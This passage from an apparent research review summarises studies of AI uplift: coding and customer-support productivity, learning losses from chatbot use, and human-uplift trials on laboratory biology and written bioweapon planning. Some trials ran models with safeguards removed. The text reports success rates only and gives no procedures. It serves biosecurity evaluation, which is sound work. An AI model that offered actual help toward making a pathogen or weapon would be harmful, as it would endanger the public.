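In the 66-firm Copilot trial, workers used the tool in only 41 percent of weeks. A study of open-source software suggests that heavy early use can also drop off quickly. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, found 806 projects on GitHub that had saved a settings file for Cursor, the code editor used in METR's first trial. They treated the date of that file as the date of adoption. No lottery decided which projects adopted Cursor, so the researchers matched them with 1,380 similar projects that never did, and estimated

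effect = change in adopting projects − change in matched projects

In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as they would have otherwise. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 55 percent in the first month and 15 percent in the second. After that, neither measure was significantly higher. The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 percent, and a measure of complexity, or how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42 percent. Much of this came from the projects having more code. With project size held constant, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9 percent.

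Complicated code takes longer to change, so the early burst could have caused the later slowdown. But in the researchers' model, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's benefit, and it rose by far less. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects still showed a speed gain in months when someone edited the Cursor settings, which fits this suspicion, but someone was also busy working on the project in those months. The researchers had no direct record of how much anyone used Cursor.

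The new editor may not have caused all of the burst. A developer who is about to build a large new feature has a good reason to try a new editor, and would have written a lot of code that month anyway. Matching projects on their past activity cannot remove this bias, which could be large here because half of the projects had three or fewer contributors.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied similar methods to newer agents that write and submit code themselves. Projects again sped up at first, but only if they had shown no sign of using AI before. Where developers already had an AI code editor, agents added speed only slightly or briefly. Warnings rose by about 18 percent and complexity by about 39 percent, and both stayed high. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) studied 509 projects that had adopted AI coding tools and reports that quality fell less in those that had saved instructions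 for the tools. Those projects were also more popular and active, so the instructions may not be the reason.

### A steadier gain in customer support

Gains lasted longer at a company that sells business software. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 of its customer-support agents, most in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers. This let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with those who did not yet. Managers chose who went first, but a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

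The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent. The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady through the end of the data.

Agents also followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time. On average they followed 38 percent. The third of agents who followed the fewest at first, under 20 percent, had increased their rate by more than half by the fifth month. Since the total gain stayed level, the gain per suggestion followed may have fallen slightly. Some of the most skilled agents may have relied on the assistant too much, since they followed more suggestions over time even though it slightly lowered the quality of their conversations.

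Support agents had less freedom to stop using the tool than open-source volunteers did. The assistant automatically offered suggestions in most chats, and part of the agents' pay depended on how quickly and successfully they worked.

### What remains without the tool

The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours, which showed how agents worked without it. Agents finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster during these outages than before they had AI, compared with 10 to 15 percent faster when the assistant was working. Learning is unlikely to explain why agents would be faster without the tool than with it, so the outage estimate is probably too high. Outages were rare, and customers who wrote in during them may have had simpler problems.

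The pattern over time is better evidence of learning. If an outage came one month after agents got the assistant, they were hardly faster than before, but if it came after three months, they were faster. Only agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start improved. They may have learned from seeing how customers responded, or they may have been people who learn quickly from anything.

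School students who practiced with a chatbot did worse on exams without it. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, students practiced, and then they took an exam without books or computers. The researchers assigned about fifty classes to practice with books and notes alone, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

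| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65% | 32% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The exam came right after the practice, so these students had learned less in the first place rather than forgotten what they had learned. Head Start's fade-out was different because its children were ahead at first and the others caught up.

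The chatbot gave correct answers only about half the time, but its mistakes explain little of the loss. Its most common kind of mistake, faulty reasoning, had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam problem. The loss more likely came from students copying answers instead of working through the problems. Their most frequent message was "What is the answer?" A more accurate model would give students even more reason to copy.

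In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers in a trial for Anthropic. They asked 52 people to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used, and gave half an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the control group. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

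The gap was widest in debugging. The control group had run into more errors and probably learned something from having to fix them alone. How people used AI seemed to matter too. Twelve participants asked for explanations or otherwise tried to understand the code, and they averaged around 70 percent on the quiz, about the same as the control group. Another twelve relied on AI to write or repair their code and averaged 33 percent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been better programmers.

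Students learned more when allowed to use AI in another experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The experiment gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with a randomly chosen group allowed to use AI. That group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group on a test without AI immediately afterward, and 3.9 points higher a week later. In standard deviations, the lead shrank less, from 0.28 to 0.21, because the control group's scores were less spread out on the second test.

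These students mostly used AI to explain things. Only 9 percent of the users had it do the work for them, and those users' advantage in essay writing was gone a week later. The time limit may also have helped, because both groups spent about the same time on the task, whereas students at home can use AI to finish early.

The Turkish trial gives the strongest evidence that how people use AI affects what they learn, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot. Changing the chatbot's instructions removed almost all of the loss in exam scores, although even the tutor version didn't raise them.

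AI may also make people give up sooner. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost access to AI solved 76 percent of reading problems, compared with 89 percent in the control group. They also skipped more problems. People who give up may still have the skill, so this loss could disappear once they get used to working alone again.

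### Thirty months in Chinese schools

Apart from the outages, all these tests came within minutes or days. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary students in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. Once students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. But their scores on monthly exams without AI fell by 20 percent within six months. Over about two years, entrance exam scores fell by 24 percent for high school and 18 percent for college.

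If these estimates are right, a short trial can badly understate what students lose. But the estimates may be biased, because students chose when to start using AI. A student who is losing interest in school may turn to AI for homework and would have done worse on exams anyway. By the end, about 80 percent of students used AI, so the comparison group was an unusual minority. The estimated loss on monthly exams is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects makes this figure roughly twice as large as it would otherwise be, but even half of it is several times Head Start's first-year effect.

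Most of the losses occurred among the four fifths of users who finished their homework suspiciously fast. Users who spent as long on it as other students lost little. This agrees with the trials in which people learned less when AI did their practice for them, though the students who kept practicing may have been more diligent to begin with.

There is less evidence that AI erodes skills people already have than that it keeps them from learning new ones. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised concern about such erosion, but *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the study's before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of AI from those of other changes. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which senior patent lawyers who had used AI then did better work without it, while junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognize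 what was worth learning from the AI's drafts.

### When everyone has the tool

A worker's gain from AI can last even after their advantage over colleagues disappears. In customer support, the AI assistant raised output by 36 percent among the least skilled fifth of agents and hardly at all among the most skilled fifth. An agent who got the assistant early pulled ahead of similar colleagues, but would have lost that lead once they got it too. The best agents lost some of their lead over less skilled agents even if their own work stayed the same.

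Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay. If the company raised its targets once everyone was faster, agents would solve more problems for the same money, while the company and its customers kept the benefit. The researchers had no data on wage changes, so they could not check whether this happened.

A randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba also narrowed the gap between agents. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer ratings rose most for the agents rated lowest before the experiment. Ratings fell for the agents rated highest, and their customers came back more often with the same problem.

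Performance gaps that AI narrows can widen again when people lose the tool. Both Turkish chatbots narrowed the differences between students during practice but not on the exam. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants kept a modest part of their gain on a follow-up without AI, but still scored 0.2 standard deviations below more educated ones.

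If everyone can produce good work with AI, the work reveals less about who is skilled. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, argues that contests without AI can help identify programmers who learned from the tool instead of letting it replace their practice. People could therefore lose their advantage at work but keep it wherever employers or schools test them without AI.

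### Programs that end and tools that stay

The best-known cases of fade-out come from programs that people left. Head Start children moved on to kindergarten, Job Corps trainees left their centers, and Canada's wage supplement stopped after three years. These programs' later results are most relevant to which gains remain after people lose an AI tool. The wage supplement had no lasting effect on pay, which is a reason not to expect much from practice alone. Lasting gains still can't be ruled out, because Perry's participants benefited as adults.

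These results are weaker evidence about a tool that people keep. In Tennessee's class-size experiment, children who stayed in small classes slightly extended their advantage. But continued treatment doesn't always preserve a difference between groups. In Canada, the control group was catching up even before the payments stopped.

An advantage from AI may not last once others have the tool. Similar catch-up occurred in earlier social experiments. GAIN's control group eventually faced work requirements too, and many of Head Start's control children went to other preschools. People without an AI tool can often catch up faster, because they may only need to open an account.

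The social experiments are little help in predicting whether people will keep using an AI tool or keep gaining as much from each use. A trainee usually takes a course once, while an office worker can decide every day whether to open Copilot.

AI also changes during a follow-up, so a result after two years depends both on how long people have used AI and on how good the current version is. In the Chinese schools, exam losses grew during a student's first six months with AI. But among students who had used it for five months, the loss shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent by June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers had adapted. A newer version doesn't always bring a larger gain. Support agents who started with a later version of their assistant gained about as much in the first month as those who had started earlier. But METR's returning developers probably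 gained more from newer tools.

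## The Active Site wet-lab trial: can AI help beginners do laboratory biology?

Studies of email, code and homework test work that people do on a computer, where an AI model can often do much of the task itself. In a wet lab, someone still has to do the work by hand. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI finished the main sequence, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. This is the largest public trial of AI uplift in a wet lab, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a benefit. A later reanalysis found that many people who failed one of the tasks had made mistakes in a step done on a computer.

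### Eight weeks with few instructions

By early 2025, AI models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, notes in a post for METR that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use the models' knowledge to make an experiment work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied or worked in biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in one laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group.

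The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

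The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including new ones released during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so blocked requests could not lower the measured uplift. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before they were randomly assigned to the AI group or the control group.

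### More people grew cells, but no more finished

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

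Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the control group (6.6 percent) finished the core sequence. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on that measure or on any single task. The strongest result was for growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group (P = 0.059). The researchers tested only for a benefit from AI. Testing for harm as well would nearly double the P value.

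Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was wider and statistically significant: 80 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63 percent of the other group. Random assignment did not determine who kept attending, so this comparison is weaker in principle. But 64 people in each group attended that often, which makes it less likely that dropouts created the gap. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

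Some of the AI group's lead in producing the virus came from its lead in growing cells, because people had to grow the cells successfully first. Of those who did, about 26 percent of the AI group and 21 percent of the control group went on to produce the virus.

Some beginners were evidently much more capable or persistent than the rest. The rates in the table imply that 14 people in the AI group produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, compared with 9 and 14 in the control group. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, instead of four in the AI group and five in the control group. The more capable beginners are also the ones an analyst of biological risk would worry about most, but only nine people finished all three tasks, which is far too few to show whether AI helps that kind of person.

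### Further along after eight weeks

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. Like the adjustment for the 59 welfare offices, it moves each task's estimate toward the average. For a new task of the same kind, the model's estimate is

success rate with AI / success rate without AI ≈ 1.42

with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 percent of beginners would succeed at a task without AI, the best guess is that 14 percent would succeed with it, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 26 percent. The model puts the chance that AI helps at all at about 86 percent.

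Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than one planned in advance. Five tasks is also a small number for estimating how much uplift varies between tasks. The interval accounts for variation across tasks and participants, but not across laboratories.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group at 21 of them. These results overlap, because a person who gets far in a task also counts as a success at every earlier step, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. A model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result gives an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

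Part of this progress was getting started. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but its requests were correct about as often as the control group's. The trial ended too early to tell whether a few more weeks would have turned this head start into more finished tasks or let the control group catch up, as control groups did in several of the welfare experiments.

### Why the trial could miss a real benefit

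Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core sequence. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large.

Success was much rarer than that, with only 6.6 percent of the control group finishing. At that rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17 percent. Since five people in the control group finished, at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

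The result is therefore strong evidence against the effect the researchers had planned for. If AI had enabled 40 percent of beginners to finish, a group of 77 would almost never contain only four finishers. But the result is only weak evidence against a doubling of the completion rate, which could still matter a lot for biological risk.

Outside forecasters had also expected both groups to do better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

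| Median forecast of the share who would finish | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the beginners the most. There were only 17 virologists, so this may be partly chance, but experts can easily forget how hard a routine technique was to learn.

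Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the control group finished, they gave a median of 0.7 percent. The forecasters treated laboratory uplift as relevant to the risk but far from the only factor, which seems sensible since the trial left out much of the process.

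### What the laboratory supplied

Participants did not have to find or equip a laboratory, or buy anything. They did each task separately, so they never had to use what they made at one stage in the next, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task. Active Site adds that the harmless virus is generally considered easier to make than influenza. Even the nine people who finished did not show that they could carry out such a project on their own.

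For these reasons, the success rates probably overstate what beginners could do outside the trial. The effect of the same conditions on the measured uplift is less clear. An AI model might also help people find suppliers and set up equipment, in which case the trial left out part of its benefit. Or these extra obstacles might stop nearly everyone, with or without AI, and AI would then make less difference than it did in the laboratory.

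Other conditions may have held the AI group back. Participants could use the models only during sessions and could not study at home. Their AI use varied enormously, as it did among the office workers who had Copilot. Forty percent of participants never uploaded a picture to a model. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but that does not show that AI was useless, since people who are struggling may ask more questions.

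Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The developers in METR's study, by contrast, still believed afterward that AI had made them faster, even though it had slowed them down.

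Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial took place at one site with mid-2025 models, and the beginners had little practice with AI. Righetti says it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

### Wrong answers on a computer-based step

The first step of the DNA assembly task needed no laboratory skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied list and decide how to join them, and an AI model with enough information should have been able to help. According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so it looked as if most had known what to do but lacked the skill.

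Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenge that reading. The team, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reexamined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Many people whose requests the original analysis had counted as correct had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so the team looked at what each person had used in their last attempt.

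| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| In the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

This changes the apparent success rate of the laboratory work itself:

original count: 12 / 56 ≈ 21%

corrected count: 12 / 29 ≈ 41%

Of the 48 people who requested materials but failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Some of them would have failed even with a workable plan, because people can still make mistakes at the bench. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32 percent of the AI group, compared with 18 percent of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who found a workable approach may also have been more careful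 in the laboratory.

In the participants' conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice, but this does not prove that bad advice explains the lack of uplift. The control group also had to choose the DNA, and 14 of its members completed the task without any AI. To know how much the models' mistakes hurt the AI group, one would need to compare how often each group chose a workable approach. A model can also give a wrong answer because the participant's question left something out.

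Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes. The older models also handled poorly written questions much worse, a serious weakness in a tool for beginners, who often don't know what information a model needs. Newer models should therefore help more with this step, though a test of the models' answers can't show how many more people would complete the task.

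This kind of improvement is common. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44 percent of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34 percent had weakened considerably. Mistakes such as miscounting letters or inventing references were among the most likely to disappear. But these findings were about models on their own. A result about people using models may change more slowly, because the people still have to learn the laboratory work.

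### Was hands-on skill the main barrier?

Biosecurity experts disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work protects against misuse by amateurs. Much of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, or know-how that people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera includes the muscle memory and trained senses that delicate procedures require, and argues that people learn these from mentors rather than from reading. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a related case in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, drawing on an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programs. She sees know-how as the real obstacle, because much of the equipment has ordinary uses and anyone can buy it. Richard Moulange took the opposing view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, arguing that the tacit-knowledge barrier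 was ending.

Some people thought the Active Site results confirmed that tacit knowledge was the barrier. Others replied that the mid-2025 models were not good enough. The reanalysis supports the second view for one step of one task, because many failures that looked like a lack of manual skill began with a wrong choice on a computer.

The control group's success in growing cells also counts against the first view. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the control group managed it with no mentor and no AI. Beginners can evidently learn at least some tacit skills from videos and repeated attempts.

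But hands-on skill still mattered. Of the 29 people who used a workable approach to assembling DNA, 17 did not complete the task. Beginners also benefited from unlimited attempts, which a real project might not allow, because someone who has to buy their own materials can't fail as often. And staff in the weapons programs had to make a whole process work reliably and on a larger scale, rather than just perform single techniques, which the trial did not test.

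The barrier therefore seems to have several parts, and AI may remove some sooner than others. Better models should make wrong plans rarer. They may also help a beginner work out why an experiment failed, but only if the beginner notices and describes the problem. If the success rate for the laboratory part of the DNA task is about 41 percent, more than half of beginners would still have no finished product after eight weeks, even with perfect advice.

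The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, because beginners with AI have done far better on computer-based biology tests than they did in this laboratory. But the reanalysis found that the models' advice also failed on a digital step, so the particular models and questions may explain part of the difference.

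The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, sounds more confident about laboratory work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites internal studies in which beginners with an LLM succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks. It also reports that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. These findings are evidence against a fixed barrier, but success with AI does not establish uplift, since more than half of Active Site's control group also succeeded at growing cells.

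### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had a more encouraging result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues studied ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five were randomly assigned to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other five to use the internet alone. Participants tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, which took about three days, and each could try twice.

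| Result | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

After the first attempt, the AI group's success rate was three times the control group's, but a gap at least this large in AI's favor would occur about a quarter of the time if AI made no difference. After two attempts, the groups differed by only one successful participant. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the control group had more than the internet to rely on.

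The trial was more useful for showing how beginners and AI work together. In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It told people to press a red button on machines that had no such button, and some people found its voice and questions distracting. ChatGPT o1 didn't seem to invent buttons, but people said its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on describing how AI changes people's work rather than on statistical tests. Detailed observation is valuable, and the reanalysis of the Active Site trial depended on notebooks and saved conversations. But without some measure of chance error, a reader could easily mistake three successes against one for proof of a large benefit.

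They also recommend tasks that almost nobody could complete without AI, so that any uplift stands out. Active Site's experience shows that this is risky, because a task that almost nobody completes even with AI provides little evidence about smaller gains. Their suggestion to divide the work into parts that people can attempt separately is safer, because some parts will usually be neither too easy nor too hard.

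### The missing repeat

Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, but no completed repeat with 2026 models appears to be public as of early December 2026. The AI developer Reflection is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The human trial the report describes for Beam itself was a written exercise.

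Time and staff are harder to find than money for a trial like Active Site's. The trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti puts its cost at $1.9 million, within the range of leading written biology tests, which cost roughly $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Righetti proposes running a trial every six months to check whether quicker tests still reflect the risk accurately. Adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once the participants and laboratory are in place.

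After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change from a repeat. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of an AI group would finish the core tasks with 2026 models, rising to 11 percent in 2030. They made those forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many people had worked from a faulty plan, so the 2026 figure may be too low. A second trial of the same size would have trouble testing it. If five people in the control group again finished, even an 11 percent completion rate in the AI group would not be a statistically significant improvement.

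## Written biorisk trials and the decisions that rest on them

Wet-lab trials are slow and rare, so most experiments on AI and biological risk ask people to answer questions or write plans. Two such trials in 2024 found no clear benefit from AI. With newer models, beginners got more than three times as many answers right as with only the internet, and PhD biologists also scored much higher with AI. Developers consider such scores when they choose safeguards for a new model, but in the most detailed recent case, the decision depended mainly on the opinions of a few experts.

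### Five trials on paper

RAND and OpenAI ran the two early trials. SecureBio and the data company Scale AI later ran one with beginners, and Anthropic has tested both beginners and biologists before releasing new models.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet, with or without an LLM | Viability of an attack plan | No significant difference |
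| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 PhD-level biologists, 50 students | Internet, with or without GPT-4 | Points out of 10 | Accuracy up 0.88 for biologists and 0.25 for students, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 beginners | Internet, with or without Claude | Detailed rubric | Higher scores with AI |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 beginners | Internet, with or without several LLMs | Mainly correct answers | About 5% correct without AI, over 17% with it |
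| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Internet, with or without Claude | Share of available points | 37% without AI, 64% with it |

RAND's teams played attackers, and the models they tested dated from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a P value of 0.64 for the difference between plans made with and without the models. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three. With only fifteen teams, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the public versions of the models refused some requests. OpenAI addressed the refusals by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Both trials tested models far weaker than today's, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

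### What "four times as accurate" means

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The confidence interval for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for a ratio of odds, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. If 5 percent of answers are correct without AI, then

odds without AI = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds with AI = 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

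share correct with AI = 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 18%

So accuracy rose about three and a half times. The interval corresponds to between 12 and 27 percent correct.

The scoring also makes the ratio look large. On three of the eight tests, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. Suppose a question has five statements and AI raises a person's chance of judging each one correctly from 60 to 75 percent. The chance of getting all five right then triples, from 8 to 24 percent. The benefit was still real, because the AI group also did better when the researchers gave partial credit.

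Ten of the 57 participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered all the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, to do longer computer tasks with or without AI. Alternating makes the comparison more precise, as it did in METR's trials. But ten people are a small basis for predicting how other beginners would do, however many questions they answer. Some participants also had experience testing language models.

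On three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison, beginners with AI beat experts without it. On a virology test, the beginners scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. Experts with AI and the same amount of time might have scored well above the beginners.

### From beginners to PhD biologists

In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the source for these details, listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then more than a year old.

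Later trials used participants with more expertise. In late 2025, PhD-level participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. Anthropic described two trials with PhD biologists in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks published at its release. In the virology trial, participants' protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, participants wrote plans for a catastrophe. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out.

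The average score can rise a lot while every plan remains unworkable. If a plan needs ten things to be right, going from four to seven is a big improvement on a rubric, but the plan still fails.

### Why AI helps more on paper than in the laboratory

On a written test, the AI can often do the whole task. In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, models working alone often beat the beginners who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 alone and the assisted beginners scored 0.253. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could have scored nearly twice as high as the assisted beginners by copying the models' answers, but copying answers is not enough to carry out an experiment on cells.

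The two kinds of trial also give people different chances to learn without AI. Scores in the internet-only group hardly improved over time, perhaps because participants weren't told when their answers were wrong. Participants in Active Site's control group could try again when they saw their cells die.

Laboratory work also dilutes an advantage in planning. Suppose AI triples the share of people with a workable plan, from 20 to 60 percent, and one in five people can carry out a workable plan with or without AI. Then

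success without AI = 20% × 20% = 4%

success with AI = 60% × 20% = 12%

The ratio is still three, but the gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 8. With 77 people in each group, that would mean about three successes in one group and nine in the other, a difference that could easily fail to reach statistical significance. This can't be the whole explanation for Active Site's result, because slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with AI than without it, and the models gave some bad advice.

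AI doesn't always help on written tasks either. Beginners gained nothing from it on only one test, a long virology task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. The researchers suggest that the control group already had what an AI might otherwise have found for it. This is plausible, and resembles Head Start, where many children in the control group already attended preschool. But the result may also reflect other problems, since the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models had refused to help.

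### How Anthropic decided on safeguards for Mythos 5.1

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, because its tests could not rule out dangerous uplift, a decision it called precautionary. If safeguards are required unless tests rule out dangerous uplift, small trials lead to more caution, because a trial with ten people per group can rule out only a very large effect. If safeguards were required only after a statistically significant result, a company could avoid them by running small trials.

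Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows how the company now decides. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. The company asks whether the model passes either of two thresholds:

- CB-1: the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
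- CB-2: the model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

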